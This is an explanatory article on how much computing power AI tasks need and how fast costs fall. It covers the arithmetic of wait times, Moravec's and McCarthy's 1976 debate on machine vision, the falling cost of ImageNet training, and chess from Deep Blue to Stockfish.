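# How much computing power AI tasks need, and when they become routine

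## What a compute requirement is, and what makes a task routine

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use compute when developers build them and again each time someone runs them. The amount of compute a task needs and the price of that compute largely determine who can use AI for the task and when. Champion-level chess once required a supercomputer and now runs on a phone. Other tasks that AI can do still cost thousands of dollars per attempt. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to forecast how much compute a given task would need and when ordinary users could afford it.

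### FLOP, training and inference

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The counts are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to build a model. A recent leading language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If every person on Earth did one FLOP each second, this would take about 400 million years, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Inference compute is the computation needed each time a user runs the finished model. One chatbot answer takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP, which everyone on Earth could do in three and a half hours at the same rate.

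The inference figure comes from a rule of thumb that a language model uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token it produces. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, assumes 100 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and an answer of 500 tokens, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second and runs at perhaps a tenth of that when serving users, so an answer occupies one chip for about a second. Epoch AI puts the rent for a chip at $2 an hour, so the answer costs about a twentieth of a cent. Training keeps chips busier, at perhaps 40% of their peak, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million at the same rent. These numbers are rough,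 and OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, but an error of two or three times hardly matters when the training run takes about a trillion times as much computation as the answer.

A task requires compute once to train a model that can do it, and again each time the model is used. Developers can shift compute from one to the other. Reasoning models, for instance, use more compute per answer because they first write out long chains of intermediate steps. In an informal trial, Epoch AI found that two early OpenAI reasoning models produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

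### A score, a method and a date

A compute requirement is the least compute that reaches a stated score on a stated task with the methods known at a stated date. The number can't be interpreted without the score, task and date.

How much compute chess needs depends on how well the program must play. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simplified case in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) then means evaluating 10⁴ positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating 10⁶. The best score at each amount of compute forms a curve called the compute frontier, and a compute requirement is one point on that curve.

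The method matters just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). This kind of gain is called algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed score. Better training data also raises it. One method's advantage over another can change with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

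*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) tracks the cost of training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy. That cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021, a factor of nearly four each year.

A compute requirement also depends on whether it includes the compute used to train earlier models. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% is a fair figure for anyone who already has BERT, but far too low for someone starting from nothing. Matching a score can therefore take much less compute than reaching it first, and the amount needed may fall very fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually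 be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked only at levels that some model had already reached, and its headline estimate is a 60-fold fall per year.

### Hardware, algorithms and budgets

Pilz and colleagues describe the road from money to performance with two functions. An investment *i* buys an amount of compute *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ stands for hardware price-performance, and that compute yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ stands for algorithmic efficiency. Put together:

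*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

A task can become feasible because chips get cheaper, methods improve, or someone spends more. Cheaper chips and better methods lower the cost of a given level of performance for everyone who has access to them, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A bigger budget helps only the spender and doesn't make the task cheaper, so budgets explain a good deal about who does a task first but very little about when it becomes cheap.

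Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that hardware price-performance has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, while its *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rate of about 1.3 times a year since the early 2010s. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency in language models grows about threefold a year. A more recent best guess from Epoch AI is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

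Budgets have grown faster than chips have improved. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while chips improve by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give about 5, which matches the yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds. Algorithms add a threefold gain each year, so *effective* compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, grows about fifteenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

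### How long the wait is

Suppose a task costs *C* today, buyers will pay *B*, and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the task costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. Setting that equal to *B* and solving gives the wait in years:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

If a task's cost must fall from $1,000 to $10 and only hardware improves, at its long-run rate of 1.3 times a year, the wait is about 17.6 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, *g* is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 and the wait is about 3.4 years. The table shows how much the wait changes with the rate.

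| What improves | Yearly factor *g* | Years from $1,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at its long-run rate | 1.3 | 17.6 |
| Hardware at its rate since 2023 | 1.49 | 11.5 |
| Long-run hardware, algorithms 2× | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Long-run hardware, algorithms 3× | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Long-run hardware, algorithms 10× | 13 | 1.8 |
| Long-run hardware, algorithms 50× | 65 | 1.1 |

Because *C* and *B* are inside a logarithm, the formula is not very sensitive to errors in them. Someone who misjudges today's cost by a factor of ten will be wrong by 1.7 years at the 3.9 rate and by nearly nine years at the hardware-only rate. Most of the uncertainty is in *g*, and there are several reasons to distrust any single value of it.

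Hardware progress is uneven. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows a gain of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend line fitted in the summer of 2024 would have greatly underestimated the later gains. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from studies of training, whereas a task with a price per attempt is mostly inference. There is fairly reassuring evidence that a similar figure applies to inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes a factor of about three to algorithms.

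Multiplying 1.3 by 3 also assumes that hardware and algorithms improve independently, which may not be true. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* points out that algorithms have improved at about the pace of hardware in fields as different as chess engines and logic solvers. This may be because cheap hardware lets researchers find better algorithms, or use ones that weren't worth using on slower machines. If so, a slowdown in chips would also slow progress in algorithms, and the wait would be longer than the formula gives.

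If the buyer's budget also grows, by a factor *h* each year, then *g* × *h* replaces *g*. A laboratory whose budget grows by a factor of 3.5 each year closes the same hundredfold gap in 1.8 years, instead of the 3.4 years that a household on a fixed budget must wait for prices to fall.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start a training run. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets to estimate how long a run can usefully last. In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed deadline, spends at a steady rate, and can't change chips or methods once the run starts. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse technology. The best length is 1/ln(*g*) years, or about nine months when *g* is 3.9, and a longer run would lose to a rival who started later.

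### Harder tasks

So far the task has stayed the same while its price fell. People also want to know how much harder a task they will be able to afford next year. Suppose the requirement multiplies by *k* for each step of difficulty. A task *d* steps up then costs *k*ᵈ times as much as the easiest one, while progress divides every cost by *g* each year. On a fixed budget, the hardest affordable task advances by

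ln(*g*) / ln(*k*) steps a year.

Both quantities are constants, so when cost falls exponentially, the difficulty a fixed budget can handle rises only linearly. In the simplified chess game, *k* is 10, meaning each extra ply takes 10 times as much compute. A player with a fixed budget gains one ply every 8.8 years if cost falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, or every 1.7 years if it falls by a factor of 3.9.

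Thompson and colleagues gathered records from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found in all five that exponential growth in computing power was associated with roughly linear improvement. In chess, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. At the oil company BP, ten times the compute was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of drilled wells that succeeded. But the easy wells were running out, and with compute held constant the success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year. On those figures, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate from falling. The records are observational, so Thompson and colleagues have to argue separately that compute caused the gains.

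A new method can change *k*. If one lets a chess program ignore half of the ten moves, *k* drops from 10 to 5. A budget of a million positions then immediately covers more than eight plies instead of six, and progress is faster afterwards. Extrapolating from the old *k* would not have predicted this. The meaning of "linear" also depends on what counts as a step. If each step doubles the length of the job, a steady number of steps a year means that the length grows exponentially.

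### Four tests of a routine task

A task is routine when AI does it reliably at a cost ordinary users accept. People can disagree about whether a task meets that definition, so four more definite tests help: the AI costs less than a person's work, the task runs on a consumer device, a small team can rebuild the system, and the results are reliable enough to use without checking. A task can pass some of these tests and fail others.

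To compare an AI's cost with a person's, we usually have to count checking and failed attempts as well as the price of one attempt. If an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, each success costs (*c* + *v*)/*p* on average. An AI that charges $10, needs $15 of a person's time to check, and succeeds half the time costs $50 per finished job, so a worker who charges $40 is cheaper. Even if the AI were free, each finished job would still cost $30 in checking.

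On a consumer device, memory is often a tighter limit than FLOP. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. In that time, the score of the best open-weight model it could run (one whose parameters anyone can download) rose from 10 to 47 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Because the memory limit didn't change, most of that gain must have come from software. This laptop is at the high end of consumer devices, but the trend is consistent with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which found in 2025 that leading performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

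A model that people can run at home may still be too expensive for them to build. The ImageNet program of 2021 can be rebuilt for $5, so it easily passes the rebuilding test. A chatbot answer passes the cost test at a twentieth of a cent, but few small teams could raise the $140 million needed to train the model behind it. Large companies can train such models far more easily. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could fit more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, into a single month. Rebuilding a model costs less than inventing it, because AI companies use several times as much compute on experiments and dead ends as on the final run, and a team that knows what worked can skip many of them.

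Of the tests for whether a task is routine, cheap compute helps least with reliability. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A program that is exactly 99% accurate still gets about one ten-digit number in ten wrong, which is acceptable for sorting old letters but not for bank transfers. Long jobs are the most likely to fail because an error can occur at each step. At 99% reliability per step, only 37% of hundred-step jobs finish without an error.

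## Machine vision: a forecast from the human eye, and what followed

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student working on robot vision, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to see as well as a person. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) argued that AI research was slow because its computers were about a million times too weak. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied within three weeks that he doubted it. Computers can now label photographs for almost nothing, so much of what they claimed can be checked.

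### From the optic nerve to a million computers

Moravec began with the retina and the nerve layers near it, because biologists had studied them in some detail. The cells there carry out simple local operations, such as detecting an edge, and programmers had written similar operations for computers. This let him estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points, or pixels. The eye handles about ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that every image goes through a thousand operations. By this estimate, human vision performs 10,000 operations a second (10 × 1,000), each covering a million pixels.

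Moravec's laboratory used a PDP-10, which ran about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS). One carefully hand-written operation took it at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, or about 160 seconds on a million pixels. To match the eye, it would have to be 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times faster. Because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture, Moravec allowed for a roughly tenfold saving and estimated that the task would need the power of 100,000 PDP-10s.

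The thousand layers are the weakest step, because he had to assume that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as the retina. He also separately estimated the computing power of the whole brain at about a million PDP-10s, assuming that 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second.

Moravec then estimated when a million PDP-10s would be affordable. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected the new microprocessor market to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and another tenfold in the five after that. In 1976, about $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so after a thousandfold fall, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million of them. By this estimate, human equivalence would be affordable in about 1986.

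The price didn't fall nearly that fast. Moravec (1998) says in *Power and Presence* that computer power doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, which works out to about 64-fold for the decade he had forecast. AI researchers didn't get even that increase, because their budgets shrank as quickly as computers improved. They used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.

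His estimate of the power needed also changed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that detecting one edge or movement takes about 100 instructions. At a million detections per image and ten images a second, the retina would need 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. His figure for the retina had hardly changed, since by the 1976 method a single layer would have needed 1,600 PDP-10s. But the factor he used to scale up from the retina to the rest of the brain had grown a hundredfold.

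Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists how his dates shifted along the way:

| When he made the forecast | Power for a whole brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 million MIPS | $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 1 million MIPS | a supercomputer | late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 million MIPS | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | a $1,000 computer | 2020s |

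The second forecast was right about the hardware. By 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and their owners wanted them for physics. By then Moravec thought matching the brain would take far more computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip easily exceeds the last forecast's 100 trillion operations a second, but it costs more than $1,000.

The 1998 paper also ranks vision tasks by the computing power they need. Following a white line takes 1 MIPS, tracking a complex grey patch takes 10, and following a road takes 100. A coarse sense of three-dimensional space takes 1,000, and finding objects in clutter takes 10,000. Each task needs ten times the power of the one before, so a computer that doubles in power every year would take 3.3 years to get from one to the next. But Moravec chose the tasks himself, so their even spacing is weak evidence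 of how much power the next task would need.

### McCarthy's reply

In his notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision or intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

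McCarthy objected most sharply to the essay's remark that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. He called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If Moravec knew such a solution, he could run it slowly on one picture and show everyone the result. By Moravec's own numbers, one picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds, which is not quite two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

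This is a sound way to test a finished program, and researchers later did something very similar. According to Moravec's 1998 paper, programs were finding objects in clutter in about an hour on 10 MIPS machines, well before anyone had a computer that could do it in seconds.

McCarthy's test is much less fair as a test of whether more power would help to find a solution. Someone who wants to improve a vision program has to change it and try it again on many pictures. Testing one change on a hundred pictures, at 160,000 seconds each, would take a PDP-10 six months. Moravec had argued in his essay that faster machines would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment, and McCarthy's test doesn't address that argument.

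A program that must learn from examples needs far more computation. AlexNet, the neural network that made machine vision practical in 2012, uses 0.77 billion FLOP to label one picture, according to Hernandez and Brown (2020) in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Training takes about three times as much per picture, because the program must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and AlexNet went through 1.28 million pictures 90 times. The table shows how long a machine as fast as the PDP-10 would take, assuming it did a million FLOP a second and had enough memory. It also includes a much easier exercise from Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, which uses a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

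| Job | FLOP | Time at a million FLOP a second |
|---|---|---|
| Label one picture with AlexNet | 7.7 × 10⁸ | 13 minutes |
| Train on CIFAR-10 to 94% accuracy, Jordan's method | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| Train to AlexNet's accuracy, 2019 method | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 190 years |
| Train AlexNet itself | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,400 years |

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a higher figure for AlexNet's training, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take about 15,000 years. So McCarthy's argument holds for running a system but not for training one. A patient researcher in 1976 could have run a good vision program if given one, but couldn't have trained one on any machine of the time.

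### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s computers could do things that people find hard, such as playing good checkers, but they could barely see or walk. Moravec described this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1998 he rated the retina alone at 1,000 MIPS and a person doing deliberate calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. By those figures, a computer needs at least a billion times as much power to match a retina as to match someone doing sums.

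Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed people find it difficult mainly because they have not yet evolved to do it well.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this is partly right. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have strongly improved an animal's chances of passing on its genes. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because being good at it helps an animal little when the rest of its species is bad at it.

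Erdil also argues that evolution must have shaped the brain's general design and its way of learning, whereas Moravec had written of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain. The human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, while Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes, so the genome can't specify the connections one by one. If so, people learn to see during their own lives, using a much more efficient method than machines do, and machines need more compute and data to compensate.

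From this, Erdil suggests a forecasting rule that the wider the gap between the average person and the best after the same amount of training, the sooner machines will take over a task. People differ enormously at mathematics, but almost everyone sees and walks roughly equally well, which makes these skills seem easy. He expected mathematics, research and software engineering to be automated early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons to be automated later. He calls the picture speculative and offers the rule as one signal among many.

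AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find both kinds dull and mostly discuss the rest, so tasks that are easy for people seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa. The essay also points out that vision was the standard example of the paradox until machine vision started to work. I find this fairly convincing as a criticism of the paradox as a general law, but the AlexNet figures still support the narrower claim that seeing takes a lot of computation.

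### From AlexNet to a classroom exercise

AlexNet succeeded at labeling the ImageNet photographs, where an answer usually counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's score on this measure, 79.1%, as their target and retrained later networks from published code until they matched it, counting the FLOP each one used. By 2019 the compute needed to reach that level had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

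The 2019 record holder, EfficientNet, needed 4 passes through the pictures, compared with AlexNet's 90, and about half as much computation per picture. But two of the later designs that Hernandez and Brown tested, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, used more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

The factor of 44 is approximate. AlexNet was already within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The figure also leaves out all failed and exploratory runs. But it starts from AlexNet, so it excludes any computing AlexNet saved over earlier methods, and Hernandez and Brown think this makes their figure an underestimate overall.

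Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred vision systems. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16-month estimate. That is a yearly gain of about 2.5 times, with a range of 1.4 to 8 times. The estimate depends heavily on the accuracy target. In their model the halving time is nearly eight months for 60% accuracy, counting only the first guess, and less than one month for 88%. Old methods could hardly reach 88% however much compute they used, so almost any new method that reaches it appears to save a huge amount.

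The dollar cost fell even faster. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* also cites the fall to $5 for 93% accuracy by 2021. The figure comes from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and InfoQ (2022) gives that report's total fall since 2017 as 223-fold. But Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) puts the fall since 2018 at only 63.6%, or less than threefold. If both numbers describe the same series, the cost fell about 80-fold between 2017 and 2018 and much more slowly after that.

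The reason seems to be DAWNBench, a contest Stanford researchers announced in 2017 that ranked entries by how quickly and cheaply they trained a network to a fixed accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that the organisers' own first run cost $2,323 and that within a year someone had done it for $12.60. Chips can't have improved 184-fold in a year, but hardly anyone had tried to make this job cheap before, and entrants could gain a lot by using their chips more fully and renting them at better prices.

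Some of the entrants were students. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), from the teaching group fast.ai, describes how a study group cut the time for CIFAR-10 to six minutes on one graphics chip, when the previous leader had taken about an hour. In August 2019 Stanford DAWN recorded an ImageNet entry that reached 93% in under 13 hours on four consumer graphics cards, for $19. By March 2020 a team at Alibaba needed less than three minutes, for $14.42.

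Training now costs very little. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak, AlexNet's original training would cost about 40 cents and the 2019 method about one cent. Small networks rarely use that much of a large chip's capacity, so the real cost may be several times higher. Hardware progress alone would have cut the cost of reaching 93% accuracy from $5 in 2021 to less than $1.50. Jordan trains a network on CIFAR-10 to 94% accuracy in 2.6 seconds on a single chip. Reaching 96% takes ten times the compute.

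Using a trained network is cheaper still. With AlexNet, an H100 running at a tenth of its peak could label over 200 million pictures for a dollar, although loading the pictures would probably cost more than labelling them. By 2017, engineers had designed networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet to label pictures on phones. Image labelling therefore passes the tests of cost, consumer hardware and rebuilding. At 93% accuracy, though, all five guesses are still wrong for about one picture in 14, which would be a serious problem in a hospital.

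### How the two positions held up

Moravec's 1976 figure for the visual system was surprisingly good. AlexNet takes images of about 224 × 224 pixels. If its computation grew in proportion to the number of pixels, processing ten one-million-pixel images a second would take about 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second. Moravec's 100,000 PDP-10s come to 10¹¹ instructions a second. Some of that agreement must be luck, because people do much more with their eyes than name objects, and AlexNet often names them wrongly.

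But the essay gave no estimate for training, which turned out to be the larger obstacle. Moravec had seen this by 1998, when he predicted that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own. That ratio is about right for AlexNet, since a machine a thousand times faster than one that labels ten of AlexNet's small pictures a second could train the network in about ten hours.

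McCarthy was right that nobody knew a brute-force solution in 1976, and right to doubt that the ideas of the time were enough. His claim that existing computers were fast enough, given good enough programming, is harder to dismiss than it looks. By 2017 a version of ShuffleNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with an eighteenth of the compute per picture, and a PDP-10 could have done that much computation in under a minute. A good enough program was therefore possible on a machine that slow, but people needed vastly faster computers to find it.

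Since then, better ideas and faster machines have contributed about equally to progress in machine vision. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AlexNet with ViT-e, one of the best recent systems in their data, and attribute 42% of the improvement to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. They also describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who more than halved the error rate of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits by adding modern techniques, without more compute or data. But a small version of the Vision Transformer, a newer design, did badly when he held it to the same compute, so some of the ideas McCarthy was waiting for also need the faster machines Moravec wanted.

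Vision may also be an unusually favourable case for Moravec. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge instead. Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a vast amount of computing power, but he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress.

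## Chess: from supercomputer to telephone

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By 2009 a phone was playing about as well. Chess is a clearer case than vision because people, supercomputers and phones have all competed at it and can be rated on the same scale. It is also a rare example of engineers forecasting how much computing power a task would need and then building a machine to meet the forecast.

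### How a program looks ahead

A chess program has an evaluation function, which turns any position into a number, and a search, which tries out moves. The evaluation mostly adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a rook about 5 and a queen about 9, then adjusts for things like the safety of the king. In its simplest form, the search plays out every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, evaluates the final positions and works backwards. It gives each earlier position the value of the best position the program can move to or, if it is the opponent's turn, the worst, because the opponent will choose that one. This method is called minimax. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, traces the design to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949.

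According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the work by about 35. Looking 12 plies ahead would mean evaluating 35¹² positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed over 500 years to choose one move.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. If it always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. Each ply then multiplies the work by about six, and 12 plies take about two billion positions, or 11 seconds. Deep Blue took about three minutes to search 12 plies, partly because it followed captures and other forcing moves much further, sometimes to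 40 plies.

Later programs got the factor below two by searching unpromising moves only shallowly, at some risk of missing a good one. A computer ten times as fast can search 1.3 plies deeper at a factor of six, and 3.3 plies deeper at a factor of two.

### What ten times the compute is worth

On the Elo scale, a player rated *x* points above an opponent should score this fraction of the points, with a draw counting as half:

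1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score 76% of the available points. Kasparov was rated about 2815 in 1997, so he could expect about 7.6 points from ten games against a grandmaster rated 2615. Masters start at around 2200 and grandmasters at 2500, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882.

Thompson and colleagues found, in records of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, that each tenfold increase in compute, measured in positions searched per second, came with a gain of 242 rating points. A lead of that size is enough to score 80% against the slower program. At that rate, a gain of 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times as much compute. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in rating.

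Exponential growth in compute brings only linear gains in chess because each extra ply of search multiplies the work by a fixed factor but adds a roughly fixed number of rating points. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper) had measured this by 1982 by having his chess machine Belle play itself at different depths. Belle gained about 200 points per ply, and each ply took six times the work, which comes to 257 points for each tenfold increase in speed. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) reports that ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997 while the number of move sequences examined grew ten-millionfold, or about 270 points for each tenfold increase.

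### The forecast behind Deep Blue

In October 1989 Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the engineers who later built Deep Blue. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) explain how they estimated the speed they would need to match him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than the machine's, and they added 200 because he had studied its games. At 200 points per extra ply of search, closing the 550-point gap required three more plies, or 6³ = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so they needed at least 150 million positions a second.

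Another 1995 paper on Deep Blue, which Thompson and colleagues quote, assumed 200 points for each *tenfold* increase in speed. That assumption would put the target nearer 400 million.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give the speeds of the machines:

| Machine | Positions per second | Result against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1989 | 700,000 | Lost 2–0 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | Lost 4–2 |
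| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average in long searches | Won 3.5–2.5 |

The forecast was close, considering that it covered a 200-fold increase in speed. But six games is a small sample, and the 1997 machine differed from its predecessor in more than speed. Between the two matches, the team increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed particular mistakes from the 1996 games. Hsu concluded from the first match that speed alone had apparently not been enough.

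Other forecasts did worse. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat one that same year. Regan describes two opposing forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner's group argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while Hsu's group projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

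The 1995 estimate extended a measured trend by only three plies, but it was still uncertain because Belle's gains had tapered off beyond eight plies. Faster machines turned out not to show this tapering.

### New software on old computers

Deep Blue's computing power reflects the methods of 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how much a later program would have needed. Hippke made Stockfish 8, an open-source program from 2016, play slower versions of itself and older programs, then matched each speed to a computer of the past. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a home PC with an Intel 486 chip from 1994. Hippke estimated that Stockfish needed 100 to 1,000 times less computing power than the PC programs of the time.

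Hippke later measured Stockfish's speed on old chips directly instead of relying on MIPS. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) moves the date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a PC to 1997, still about ten years before the PC programs of the day reached that level. Hippke considers the new date closer to reality.

By both estimates, a home PC running the right program could have matched Kasparov in 1997. In Hippke's data, Stockfish reaches a rating of 2850 by examining roughly 85,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion. The comparison is rough, because programs do different amounts of work on each position and ratings from games between programs correspond only loosely to human ratings.

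Programs that evaluate positions with a neural network lose more playing strength on slow machines than conventional programs do. They can beat conventional programs on modern hardware, but one of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s Pentium. Some older computers can't run such a network. As with the Vision Transformer, part of the newer method's benefit depends on newer hardware.

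Hippke also tried the reverse test, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest of its day, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish on a modern computer. Losing every game doesn't show how large the gap is, so Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good PC processors costing less than about $1,000 became roughly eight times as fast at running Stockfish.

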